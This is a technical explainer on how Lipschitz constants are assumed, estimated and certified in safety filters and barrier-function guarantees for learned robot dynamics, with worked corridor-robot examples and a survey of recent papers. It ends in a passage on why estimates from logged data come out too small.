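# Lipschitz constants in safety guarantees for learned dynamics: how they are assumed, estimated and certified

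## What a Lipschitz constant is and why a safety filter needs one

A Lipschitz constant is a number that limits how fast a function can change. If a function has Lipschitz constant 3, then moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most three times that distance, wherever the move starts. Control engineers want to prove that a machine will stay out of danger when their only description of how it moves is a model fitted to data. Many of these proofs rely on a Lipschitz constant that someone has to supply.

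### A robot, a wall and a filter

Take a wheeled robot driving down a corridor towards a wall. Its *state* is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, here its distance from the wall and its speed. Its *input* is whatever the controller can choose, here how hard to brake or accelerate. Ten times a second the controller picks an input, and state and input together determine the state a tenth of a second later. This is a *dynamical system*, and the rule that turns the current state x and input u into the next state is its *true dynamics*, f:

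next state = f(x, u)

Nobody knows f exactly. A data sheet may list the robot's mass, but f also depends on quantities the sheet doesn't list, such as the grip of worn tyres on this particular floor. Engineers therefore log a few thousand steps of driving and fit a *learned model* g, usually a neural network, that approximates f. The *model error* f − g is the difference between the actual next state and the predicted one.

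The safety constraint in the corridor is that the distance to the wall stays above zero. A robot can satisfy this constraint now and still be unsafe. If it is 20 centimetres from the wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second, no ordinary brakes will stop it in time. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the field by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), therefore ties safety to *invariance*, which means the engineer has to find a set of allowed states that the system can stay inside for ever.

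A *safety filter* enforces this. It sits between the controller and the machine, checks each proposed input against a model, and changes any input that might violate the constraints. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a version that works with any learning algorithm as the controller. At every step, this filter searches for a backup trajectory that starts with the proposed input and ends in a known set of safe states. It leaves the input unchanged if it finds one and otherwise alters the input as little as it can. Other filters do more of the computation in advance. Some compute every state from which the machine can still avoid a violation. Others use a *barrier function*, a score that is non-negative inside the safe set, and reject any input that would make the score fall too fast in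 one step.

All of these calculations use a model of the dynamics that is somewhat wrong. Schoellig and colleagues stress that the guarantees are valid only if their assumptions hold, and one common assumption is that the model error never exceeds a known bound. The engineer can measure the error at the logged steps but not anywhere else.

### The inequality

Let h be a function and Z the set of inputs under consideration, its domain. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of h on Z if

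‖h(z₁) − h(z₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖z₁ − z₂‖  for all z₁ and z₂ in Z.

The double bars denote a *norm*, which measures the length of a vector. For the robot, each z is a state together with an input. Any number larger than a valid L also satisfies the inequality, so *the* Lipschitz constant means the smallest valid L.

For a function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope that a straight line joining two points on the graph can reach or approach. The sine function has constant 1. The function x² has constant 6 on the interval from −3 to 3, but none on the whole number line, because it keeps getting steeper. A function can be continuous and bounded on a short interval and still have no Lipschitz constant there. The square root, for example, has none on the interval from 0 to 1 because its graph is infinitely steep at zero.

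For a function with several inputs and outputs, the *Jacobian* replaces the slope. It is the matrix of partial derivatives, and its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when only input j changes. The norm of the matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small step. For a smooth function on a convex domain (one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points), the Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm on the domain, or the least upper bound of the norms if no point attains a largest value. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states this equality for functions with a single output.

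Safety proofs rely on the fact that the largest Jacobian norm of a function is a Lipschitz constant for it. Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap (2026) write out the short argument in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets*. The change in the function between two points is the integral of its derivative along the straight line joining them, and each segment of that line contributes at most the largest Jacobian norm times the segment's length.

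The argument fails if the walk leaves the domain. Suppose a function's domain consists of the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1.1 to 2, and the function equals 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Its derivative is zero everywhere, but its value rises by 1 between the points 1 and 1.1, so its Lipschitz constant is 10. Obstacles often cut pieces out of safe sets. Sangeerth and colleagues allow such sets, so they bound the derivative over the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the safe set.

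Many neural networks are not smooth either. The ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph has a kink at zero. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) replaced the Jacobian at a kink with a *generalized* Jacobian, the set of limits of Jacobians at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of those limits. They also pointed out that standard software can compute the wrong slope at a ReLU's kink. For example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but automatic differentiation in PyTorch returns 2 at zero.

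### Which region, which norm, which units

A *global* constant holds for all inputs, and a *local* constant holds on a stated region. (Textbooks also call a function "locally Lipschitz" if it has some finite constant near every point, but this doesn't limit how large the constant is.) Local constants are never larger than the global one and are often much smaller. *On the Stability of Datatic Control Systems* (2024), a study of systems known only through recorded data, found global constants often too loose to verify stability and used a separate local constant at each data point instead.

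The constant is valid only while the system stays in the region. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a one-dimensional system and a straight-line model of it. On the interval from −1 to 2, the model error has Lipschitz constant 0.1919, and outside the interval the constant can be larger. The reasoning is somewhat circular, because the planner uses the constant to keep the system in the region where the constant is valid. Knuth and colleagues deal with this by steering only towards points that lie at least one worst-case model error inside the edge. A system that starts in the region then remains in it even when the model is as wrong as the bound allows.

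The value also depends on the choice of norm and units. Suppose the robot's braking command is held fixed and the robot coasts, so that its speed stays the same and its next distance is the current distance minus 0.1 times its speed. With distance in metres and speed in metres per second, the Lipschitz constant of this map is about 1.05 in the Euclidean norm and 1.1 in the norm that takes the largest absolute entry of the vector. Recording distance in centimetres, with speed still in metres per second, raises the Euclidean constant to about 10.1, even though the robot has not changed. The distances between data points also change with the units, so multiplying a constant computed in one set of units by distances in another gives a worthless bound.

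Combining positions, speeds and motor commands into a single length is crude, and some methods avoid it. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a global bound on the whole state in its theory, but in operation its method checks each component of the state with its own local constant.

### Between the data points

Suppose the robot's log contains a step that ended 8 centimetres from the wall. The robot's current state is 0.03 away from the state in which that step began, with position measured in metres and velocity in metres per second, and the controller proposes the same input as in that step. Where will the robot be a tenth of a second from now?

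We cannot determine the next state from the log alone, because a function can pass through every logged point, however many there are, and take any value in between. A Lipschitz constant limits how far those values can be from the logged ones. If f has constant 1.5, the next state lies within 1.5 × 0.03 = 0.045 of the logged outcome, so the robot ends the step at least 3.5 centimetres from the wall. If the constant is 4, the next state could be 0.12 away, and the filter cannot rule out a collision.

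*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Neural Optimal Control* (Strong, Surya and colleagues, 2026) builds a control method on this step. It uses one Lipschitz constant for changes in the state and another for changes in the control input. To bound the velocity at a new point, the method draws a ball around each measured velocity. The ball's radius is the first constant times the distance in state between the measured point and the new one, plus the second constant times the distance in input. The true velocity at the new point must lie in that ball, and the controller plans for the worst velocity in it. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) uses the same extrapolation to find a barrier function from sampled steps.

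Both methods take the constants as given, which is normal in this literature. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) assumes a known constant for the functions that score a controller's performance and safety, and argues that an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant is more intuitive than what a competing method assumes. That seems fair, since an engineer can at least picture how abruptly a machine's response might change. The Data-Driven Hamiltonian paper adds that finding such constants takes far less modelling effort than identifying f. This is also plausible, because one or two numbers replace a whole function, but those numbers have to hold at every point of the region, including points the system has never visited.

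### Three functions, three constants

So far we have discussed only the Lipschitz constant of f. Proofs also use the constants of g and of f − g, and it is easy to confuse them.

The Lipschitz constant of the learned model g is the easiest to bound, because the engineer has the network's weights. An ordinary feedforward network with Lipschitz-continuous units always has a finite constant, and a computer can bound it without running the robot. But because the bound is calculated from the network alone, it gives no information about the robot itself. For example, a model that always predicts the same next state has a constant of zero, but the robot's real motion can still change abruptly when it reaches an icy patch of floor.

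The constant of f − g limits how quickly the model's error can grow between a logged point and a new one. Knuth and colleagues use it to turn measured errors at training points into a limit on the error across a region. The constants of f and g give only a loose range for it. Luo and colleagues show that the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, and the same holds for a difference. If f has constant 3 and g has constant 2.9, then f − g has a constant between 0.1 and 5.9. It is at the low end when the model is steep in the same places and directions as the robot, and at the high end when the model slopes one way where the robot slopes the other. Matching the overall steepness of f does not prevent the second case.

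A small model error can have a large Lipschitz constant. An error of 0.001 · sin(5000x) ripples by only a millimetre but has constant 5, while the error of a model that always predicts a distance 5 centimetres too long has constant zero. Sangeerth and colleagues need limits on both the size of the error and how fast it varies, and they derive the two separately.

For some systems, it is doubtful that a useful Lipschitz constant exists. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) studies safety filters that use a *latent* state, a compressed description produced by a learned world model. The paper acknowledges that the continuity of such latent spaces is poorly understood in general, and that physical contact can make the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics high. For example, a robot's speed changes almost instantly when it touches a wall.

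### Too large and too small

Overestimating the constant is less serious than underestimating it, because a value above the true one still satisfies the inequality and every proof that uses it still holds. But the filter then allows for changes that cannot happen, so the robot stops further from the wall than it has to or, in the extreme case, is never allowed to move. Wabersich and Zeilinger named reliance on Lipschitz-based estimates among the reasons why earlier learning-based predictive controllers tended to be overly conservative. In the Data-Driven Hamiltonian, doubling both constants doubles the radius of every ball, and the controller then plans for the worst velocity in the larger ball. An operator can see the lost performance and decide to accept it.

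If the value used is below the true constant, the inequality is false for some pair of points, and a proof that assumes it no longer applies. In the example of the robot whose log ends 8 centimetres from the wall, if the true constant is 4 because grip changes sharply there, but the engineer has entered 1.5, the filter computes a clearance of 3.5 centimetres and passes the input. The robot may well stop in time, since the dynamics change less sharply at many points in the region than at the worst one. But the certificate no longer guarantees this, and nothing signals the error. If anything, the system looks better, because a filter with a smaller constant intervenes less and the robot gets more done.

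Knuth and colleagues rest their guarantees on an overestimate of the smallest Lipschitz constant, and accept that a looser estimate can make planning more conservative. Getting an overestimate is hard because sampling tends to underestimate the constant. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, notes that the constant is a supremum over the entire space, so without sampling every point, one can put a lower confidence bound on it but cannot estimate an upper one.

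## Choosing which constant the safety proof needs

The Lipschitz constant a safety proof needs depends on what the proof has to show. Bounding the model's error between logged points requires the constant of f − g. Checking a barrier function at sampled states requires the constants of f and of the barrier. Predicting twenty steps ahead requires the constant of f or of g, whichever is easier to bound. The derivations are short, and they also show how the constant combines with the density of the data, and so how large it can be before a filter stops being useful.

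### Error between data points

Suppose the engineer has measured the model error at a logged point (x̄, ū) and wants to limit it at a new point (x, u). The error at the new point equals the error at the logged point plus the change in f − g from one to the other. That change is at most L times the distance between the points, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f − g. The length of a sum of vectors never exceeds the sum of their lengths (the *triangle inequality*), so

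‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖ ≤ L · ‖(x, u) − (x̄, ū)‖ + ‖f(x̄, ū) − g(x̄, ū)‖.

Knuth and colleagues get a single number for a whole domain D by taking the worst case of each term:

ε = L · b + e

The *dispersion* b is the largest distance from any point of D to its nearest training point, and e is the largest error at any training point in D. In their one-dimensional example, L is 0.1919, b is 0.3633 and e is 0.1161, which gives ε = 0.1859 (the inputs are rounded, so the last digit can differ). More than 60 per cent of ε comes from e. Halving b by sampling twice as densely would lower ε only to about 0.151, while halving e at the same L would lower it to about 0.128.

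Given ε, the engineer can treat the real system as the model plus an unknown error of length at most ε at each step. Schoellig and colleagues call this a bounded disturbance and distinguish it from a probabilistic description of the uncertainty. The derivation assumes that f is deterministic. If noise can send the same state and input to two different outcomes, no finite Lipschitz constant fits both.

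The bound applies only within a limited domain, which Knuth and colleagues build from the training data. They discard training points where the model fits unusually badly and draw a ball of radius r around each remaining point. The union of these balls is the *trusted domain*. As the previous section described, their planner steers only towards points at least ε inside the edge of this domain. This is easy to check when r is larger than ε, because any point within r − ε of a retained training point qualifies.

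But r and ε depend on each other. No point of the trusted domain is further than r from a training point, so ε is at most L·r + e. This is smaller than r exactly when

r > e / (1 − L),

and only if L is below 1. With the one-dimensional figures, any radius above about 0.144 would do. If L is 1 or more, enlarging the balls raises the error bound at least as fast as the radius, and the condition can never hold. The constant may also change when the balls grow, since it now has to hold on a larger region. Knuth and colleagues therefore work in a loop: they choose r, estimate L on the resulting domain, compute ε, and enlarge r if it is still too small. If L reaches 1, their algorithm reports failure.

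### Barrier functions checked at finitely many points

Strong and colleagues give their barrier function W the opposite sign from the score in the previous section, so W(x) ≤ 0 means safe. W is valid if at every state some allowed input leads to a next state x⁺ with

W(x⁺) ≤ γ · W(x),

where γ is a non-negative number that may differ between regions. If W(x) is zero or less, so is the right-hand side, and the next state is safe too. Repeating the argument keeps the system in the safe set for ever.

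This inequality has to hold at infinitely many states, but the engineer has logged transitions from only some of them. Strong and colleagues handle the rest with a covering argument. They tile the region with triangles (simplices in higher dimensions) whose corners are the sampled states, and they make W affine on each triangle. A ReLU network also produces a piecewise affine function.

Take any state x inside a triangle whose longest edge has length c. Every corner is at most c away, so the next state from x lies within L · c of the next state logged at each corner, where L is now the constant of f. If the slope of W is nowhere steeper than s, then W at the next state from x exceeds its value at a corner's next state by at most s · L · c. It is therefore enough to check, at the corners alone, that

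W(x⁺) + s · L · c < γ · W(x).

W is linear on the triangle, so its value at x is a weighted average of its values at the corners, and the original inequality follows for x. If the inputs differ between corners, the input applied at x is their average with the same weights, and c also includes the differences between them.

The margin is therefore the product of the barrier's slope s, the Lipschitz constant L of the dynamics and the cell size c. The optimisation that constructs W can keep s small, and more sampling reduces c, but L is a property of the machine. In one test, Strong and colleagues used L = 4.05 on a square of side 2 with grid spacing 0.02, which took 10,201 samples. Cutting each grid square along its diagonal gives a c of about 0.028 and a margin of about 0.115 per unit of slope. If L doubled, keeping the same margin would require halving the spacing, which takes four times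 as many samples in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six.

The margin also limits which safe sets the method can find. Strong and colleagues point out that their condition accepts a set only if the system maps every boundary point strictly inside it. A set can be safe and still fail because a single boundary point maps back onto the boundary. Their condition uses the size of each cell separately, so they can sample densely near the boundary and sparsely elsewhere.

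Strong and colleagues assume that the engineer knows a value of L, "not necessarily tight". They call this reasonable in a data-driven setting because many methods exist for estimating the constant from data, and cite five, the oldest from 1973. But estimates from samples tend to be too small, which weakens this justification. The experiments do not test the assumption, because the test systems have known equations. For the system with L = 4.05, differentiating the equations gives a largest Jacobian norm of about 4.03 on the square, so 4.05 is a valid and nearly tight upper bound, but an engineer with only a log cannot do this calculation.

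The same mismatch appears within a single algorithm in work by Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*. They check a barrier function h on samples spread so that every state in the safe set is close to one of them. Moving from a sample to a state a distance ρ away can change h at the next state by up to L_h · L_f · ρ and h at the current state by up to L_h · ρ, where L_h and L_f are the constants of the barrier and the dynamics. The samples must be close enough together for these changes not to use up the slack in the barrier condition:

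ρ ≤ slack / (L_h · L_f + (1 − ᾱ) · L_h)

The number ᾱ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe set. The slack is larger deep inside the set than near its edge, so Mulagaleti and Del Prete divide the set into layers and sample the inner ones more sparsely. In their two-dimensional example, with L_f = 1.4325, L_h = 1.6854 and ᾱ = 0.4, the formula allows a distance of about 0.04 in the innermost layer and 0.0034 in the outermost. Using 32 layers cut the number of samples from about 2.79 million to 274,000.

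The proof requires values at least as large as the true constants. For the barrier, which is a neural network, Mulagaleti and Del Prete refer to established methods for bounding the Lipschitz constants of such networks. For the dynamics, they suggest sampling many pairs of states and taking the largest difference quotient, but they call the result "a lower bound to L_f", so it may be too small for the proof. They leave the study of better methods to others. Their L_f is the constant of the *closed-loop* system, in which the controller chooses the input from the state, so it depends on how abruptly the controller reacts as well as on the machine.

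### Prediction over a horizon

A predictive filter has to look further ahead than one step. It starts from the current state x₀ and uses the model to predict states z₁, z₂ and so on for a planned sequence of inputs, while the real system goes through x₁, x₂ and so on under the same inputs. Let e_k be the distance between the real and predicted states after k steps. After one more step,

e_{k+1} = ‖f(x_k, u_k) − g(z_k, u_k)‖ ≤ ‖f(x_k, u_k) − f(z_k, u_k)‖ + ‖f(z_k, u_k) − g(z_k, u_k)‖ ≤ L · e_k + ε.

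The old error grows by at most a factor L, the constant of f with respect to the state, and the model adds a new error of at most ε. Since both sequences start from the same state, e₀ is zero, e₁ is at most ε, e₂ is at most ε(1 + L), and in general

e_k ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) = ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1).

The sum is kε when L is 1. When L is less than 1, the sum never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the horizon. When L is greater than 1, it grows exponentially with k.

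The filter surrounds the predicted trajectory with a *tube* of radius e_k and requires the whole tube to avoid the obstacles. With ε = 0.01, the radius after 20 steps is 0.573 for L = 1.10 and 0.331 for L = 1.05. An engineer who enters 1.05 when the true value is 1.10 therefore underestimates the constant by less than 5 per cent but the final radius by about 42 per cent. Overestimates are magnified in the same way. L = 1.5 gives a radius of 66, which is useless for planning in a corridor.

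Shorter time steps do not help much. If F is the rate of change of the state in continuous time and T is the length of a step, the next state is roughly x + T · F(x, u). Its Lipschitz constant in x is at most 1 + T · L_F, where L_F is the Lipschitz constant of F in x. Halving T brings this bound closer to 1 but doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same time. Over a fixed time t, the growth factor approaches e^(L_F·t) as T shrinks.

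The engineer can instead add and subtract g(x_k, u_k) rather than f(z_k, u_k), which gives the same formula with the Lipschitz constant of g in place of that of f. This is attractive because g is a known network. However, the error bound ε then has to hold at the states the real system visits rather than at the predicted ones, so the whole tube has to stay inside the trusted domain. The bound also still contains the constant of f − g, so certifying the network does not remove the unknown constant from the proof.

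Feedback during the horizon changes the factor again. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, study a system that learns its dynamics while driving or flying and must stay safe throughout. They assume Lipschitz constants for the true dynamics (L_f), the policy that picks the inputs (L_π) and the width of the model's confidence interval. They bound the closed-loop constant by L_f(1 + L_π) and define the same geometric sum as above. They also use a larger sum with an extra constant in the factor. Such a term can arise when the error bound varies from state to state, because the bound may then be larger at the real state than at the predicted one.

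A product of constants cannot reflect the stabilising effect of feedback. For example, the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u with the policy u = −0.7x has the closed loop x⁺ = 0.5x, so errors halve at every step. In the norm that Prajapat and colleagues use, f has constant 2.2 and the policy has constant 0.7, so the product bound is 2.2 × (1 + 0.7) = 3.74 and the predicted tube grows exponentially. An engineer who can bound the closed loop directly should do so. To justify the existence of a constant for f, Prajapat and colleagues assume that f belongs to a class of smooth functions defined by a kernel, with a known limit on its complexity. Common kernels then imply Lipschitz continuity, but the limit on complexity is itself an assumption.

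Knuth and colleagues avoid this growth by correcting the error at every step. Their model has the form g₀(x) + g₁(x)u, so when the real system is up to ε from the plan, the controller can solve a linear equation for an input that the model predicts will return it to the plan in one step. The Lipschitz constants of g₀ and g₁ bound how much this equation can change within that distance, so they can be used to check that a solution exists and stays within the actuators' limits. If it does, the tracking error remains at most ε for the whole trajectory. The method works only for systems with at least as many inputs as states, which rules out the corridor robot, with its two states and one input.

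A proof can also bound how fast the *slope* of the dynamics changes. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) propagates an ellipsoid of possible states along the predicted trajectory, using a straight-line approximation of the dynamics at each step. If the gradient of the dynamics has Lipschitz constant ℓ, the approximation error at distance d from the ellipsoid's centre is at most ℓd²/2, or 0.005 for ℓ = 1 and d = 0.1. The method needs two more constants, one for the scale of the process noise and one for the measure used to decide where the model is reliable.

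Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the ellipsoids on a simulated cart-pole (a cart balancing a pole), taking the constants for the gradient and the noise as known. The ellipsoids contained the states reached in 100,000 simulated runs. On the benchmarks, which included a drone with 12 states, they used a simpler calculation without these constants and set the constant for the reliability measure to zero. They acknowledge that this breaks the formal guarantees. The filter still led to fewer constraint violations than an earlier one based on neural networks, which is evidence that it works in practice but doesn't support the theorem.

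### Between control updates

All of the above concerns the state at the moments when the controller acts. In between, the input stays fixed and the machine keeps moving. Once the state has moved a distance d since the last update, it is changing at a rate of at most ‖F(x_k, u_k)‖ + L_F · d. Integrating this over an interval of length T shows that the state can move at most

‖F(x_k, u_k)‖ · (e^(L_F·T) − 1) / L_F

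before the next update. If the state starts out changing at 3 units per second, L_F is 1 per second and T is a tenth of a second, the limit is about 0.316. A filter that checks constraints only at the updates can add this distance as a margin.

Delays lengthen the interval that the bound must cover. The filter in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* compares the current state with a nearby state that has a known safe step. Over a step of length T, the two next states differ by at most (1 + T · L_x) times the distance between the current states, plus T · L_u times the difference between the inputs, where L_x and L_u are the Lipschitz constants of F in the state and the input. If a delay keeps the same input active for several steps, the paper replaces T with the total time and scales the constants to match. In its test case,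 a flexible aircraft wing, the controller updates 1,000 times per second and the actuation delay is 8 milliseconds, or eight steps.

The paper obtains the state constants by changing one component of the state very slightly and evaluating the dynamics again, which measures the slope at the current state. But the bound compares that state with another some distance away, and the slope may be steeper between them. The paper leaves global estimates, which would give stronger guarantees, to future work.

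### Whose constant recent filters use

Some recent filters need the constant of a function that the designer chose, such as a barrier or the distance to an obstacle, which is much easier to find. For example, if the safety margin is the plain distance to the nearest obstacle, moving one metre changes it by at most one metre, so its constant with respect to position is 1.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) bounds the prediction error with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a bound that new errors exceed at about a chosen rate. If that bound is Γ and the margin function has Lipschitz constant L, the filter allows an action only when the predicted margin is above 2LΓ. This condition does not involve a Lipschitz constant of f. However, the margin compares two quantities that both depend on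 the predicted state, and the derivation assumes that each has a constant of at most 1. The guarantee also holds only with a certain probability.

*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) also avoids using f directly. Its filter checks commands against a known reference model, and an adaptive controller makes the uncertain machine follow that model. Lipschitz bounds then turn the tracking error into a limit on how much the barrier's value can differ between the machine and the model.

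The true dynamics can return through the back door. For its learned barrier, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* includes a proof that the constant of the safety value function is at most

L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)},

where L_ℓ is the constant of the margin function that separates safe from failed states and γ is now a discount factor just below 1. The proof requires γL_f < 1. With γ = 0.99, L_f has to be below about 1.01, a strict condition for a robot that touches things. The paper uses the result mainly as a reason to make the margin function smoother, by penalising steep gradients during training. This lowers the steepness at the points where training evaluates it, but does not certify a bound.

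The weakest substitution appears in *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a learned model of traffic. Its safety proof contains the Jacobian norm of the true dynamics, which are not available, so the proof uses the norm of the learned model's Jacobian "as a proxy". A model can be smooth where real traffic changes abruptly, so the inequality may not hold after this substitution. The proof also uses the relative model error to bound the error at an individual state, but it defines that relative error as an average, which cannot provide such a bound.

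| Filter or certificate | Constant of which function | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and colleagues (2025) | True dynamics | Assumed; the test systems have known equations |
| Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025) | Closed-loop dynamics; barrier | Dynamics estimated from sampled pairs; barrier can be bounded from its network |
| Prajapat and colleagues (2025) | True dynamics, confidence width, policy | Assumed |
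| *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) | Dynamics, in state and input | Estimated at each step from small perturbations |
| *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) | Margin function; dynamics | Margin smoothed in training; dynamics assumed |
| *Adaptive Shielding* (2025) | Safety margin function | Assumed |
| Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) | Gradient of the dynamics, noise scale, reliability measure | Assumed in the theory; dropped in the benchmarks |
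| *Safe Urban Traffic Control* (2026) | Lyapunov function (a score that should fall over time); true dynamics | Lyapunov function assumed; dynamics replaced by the learned model |
| Data-Driven Hamiltonian (2026) | True dynamics, in state and input | Assumed |

These nine are a selection, but none certifies an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of unknown dynamics. Where certification is feasible, the designer knows the function's formula.

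### Bounding f or bounding f − g

An engineer who wants to bound the next state at a point that was not logged can often choose between two Lipschitz constants. Without a model, the nearest logged outcome serves as the prediction, and the error is at most the constant of the true dynamics f times the dispersion b. With a learned model g, the error is at most ε = L · b + e, where L is the constant of f − g and e is the training error. The model's bound is smaller only if L is far enough below the constant of f to offset e, which happens if the model captures most of the variation in f.

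The model usually captures at least one large part of the true dynamics f. A machine's next state is mostly its current state x plus a small change, so f contains x itself. In the quadrotor that Knuth and colleagues simulated, the state does not change when all inputs are zero, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at least 1. They built the same x term into the model, so it cancels exactly when the model is subtracted from f, and they estimated the constant of the remaining error at about 0.216. The trusted domain requires a constant below 1, so a bound on f could not have met that condition.

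A smaller constant greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose the filter can tolerate an error of 0.1 and the model's largest training error is 0.02. Every point must then lie within 0.37 of a data point if the constant is 0.216, but within 0.1 if the constant is 1. The quadrotor has six states and six inputs, so a grid over them has 12 dimensions, and making its spacing 3.7 times finer takes more than six million times as many points.

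In a barrier check, the engineer can also use a model to evaluate the barrier at the predicted next state, for as many states as computing time allows, without running the machine. The model's error changes the barrier's value by at most the slope of the barrier times ε. The margin then depends on the Lipschitz constant of f − g instead of that of f.

A bound on the Lipschitz constant of f remains valid when the engineer retrains the network, as long as the machine and the region stay the same. But f − g changes with every new set of weights, so its smaller constant has to be bounded again. A lower training error does not guarantee a lower ε, because a small error can still have a large Lipschitz constant.

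The small constant is also harder to prove. Physical knowledge, such as the largest force a motor can produce, may limit how fast f changes. But combining that limit with a bound on how fast g changes gives only the sum of the two, which is never smaller than the bound on f alone, so the advantage is lost. Terms that cancel exactly, like the current state in the quadrotor, are an exception. For the other terms, the engineer has to measure the error at many points and infer how fast it can change.

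## Estimating the constant from data

An engineer who has no formula for the model error f − g still has the log. Each pair of logged points gives a difference quotient, the change in output between the two points divided by the distance between their inputs, and the largest quotient is an obvious estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Strongin proposed a version of it in 1973 for global optimisation, the search for the highest or lowest point of a function that one can evaluate but has no formula for:

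L̂ = r · max ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ / ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖  over all pairs i ≠ j

Here zᵢ is a logged state paired with its control input, yᵢ is the output at that point, and r is a factor the user chooses. To estimate the constant of f − g, the engineer sets yᵢ to the measured next state minus the predicted one. According to Huang's doctoral thesis, *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (2023), most later estimators for functions of unknown form extend this formula.

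### Why the estimate is too small

With r = 1 and exact measurements, the estimate cannot exceed the true constant L. By the definition of L, ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ ≤ L · ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ for every pair of points in the domain, so every quotient, including the largest, is at most L. Extra data can raise the estimate but never lower it, and the estimate reaches L only if the log contains a pair whose quotient equals L.

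The factor r is meant to make up for this. *Acceleration of univariate global optimization algorithms working with Lipschitz functions* (2013) calls it a "reliability parameter" and requires it to be above 1. An optimiser uses the Lipschitz constant to discard regions that cannot contain the optimum. If the constant is too small, it may discard the region that does, and a larger r makes this less likely. The optimiser also updates its estimate as it evaluates new points. An underestimate usually leads to a worse answer in optimisation, but in a safety filter it invalidates the guarantee.

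Multiplying the largest observed quotient by r gives a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L exactly when that quotient is at least L/r. For example, r = 2 is enough if the slope between some logged pair is at least half the function's steepest slope. The engineer cannot check this without knowing L, so choosing r means guessing how far the largest observed quotient falls below L.

### A bump between the samples

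Suppose the model error on the interval from 0 to 1 is 0.1x plus a narrow triangular bump centred at 0.51, with a half-width of 0.005 and a height of 0.025. In the corridor, a seam in the floor might cause such a bump. The bump rises 0.025 over a distance of 0.005, which is a slope of 5. Adding the background slope of 0.1 gives a true Lipschitz constant of 5.1.

An engineer who samples every 0.02, starting at 0, gets 51 exact measurements. The bump runs from 0.505 to 0.515, between the samples at 0.50 and 0.52, so all 1,275 quotients equal 0.1. The estimate is therefore 0.1, which is too small by a factor of 51, and setting r to 2 or even 10 still leaves it too small. Nothing in the data reveals the error. Refining the spacing from 0.1 to 0.05 and then 0.02 would give an estimate of 0.1 each time, which looks like convergence. Statistical corrections that fit a distribution to the largest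 quotients would have no variation to fit.

If the engineer shifts the grid by 0.01, one sample lands on the bump's peak, but its neighbours are 0.02 away. The largest quotient is then (0.002 + 0.025)/0.02 = 1.35, and r would still have to be about 3.8.

With random sampling, the result no longer depends on where the grid points fall, and the engineer can calculate the chance of missing the bump. Each uniform sample has a 1 per cent chance of landing in the bump, so n samples all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ. This is about 60 per cent for 50 samples and 5 per cent for 300. But the engineer needs at least two samples on the rising side to get an estimate of 5.1, and with 300 samples the chance of that is only about 44 per cent.

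Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, derived a general formula for the chance that an estimate of this kind is valid. They round the largest quotient up to the next value on a fixed list, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the bump example, a single quotient above 4 is then enough, because it rounds up to 8. With n independent, uniformly random samples (n even), the estimate is valid with probability at least

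1 − (1 − Γ)^(n/2),

where Γ is the chance that two random points have a quotient above 4. For the bump, Γ is about 0.00007, and the formula gives 95 per cent only from about 86,000 samples. This is pessimistic, since the formula counts n/2 separate pairs while the estimator uses all of them. A bigger drawback is that calculating Γ takes the formula for the bump, which the engineer doesn't have.

Steep pairs also become rarer as the dimension d grows. Malherbe and Vayatis show that for a function with Lipschitz constant k on the unit cube, the chance that two random points have a quotient above t · k is at most 5e^(−cdt²), for a fixed c > 0. Random points in a high-dimensional cube are nearly always far apart, so their quotients measure average slopes over long distances and miss short steep stretches.

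### Directions missing from the log

Random sampling of the whole domain is often impossible on a real machine. A careful operator keeps the robot away from walls, so the logged data contain few states near them. The data may also contain hardly any pairs with the same state and different inputs, because a controller chooses its input from the state.

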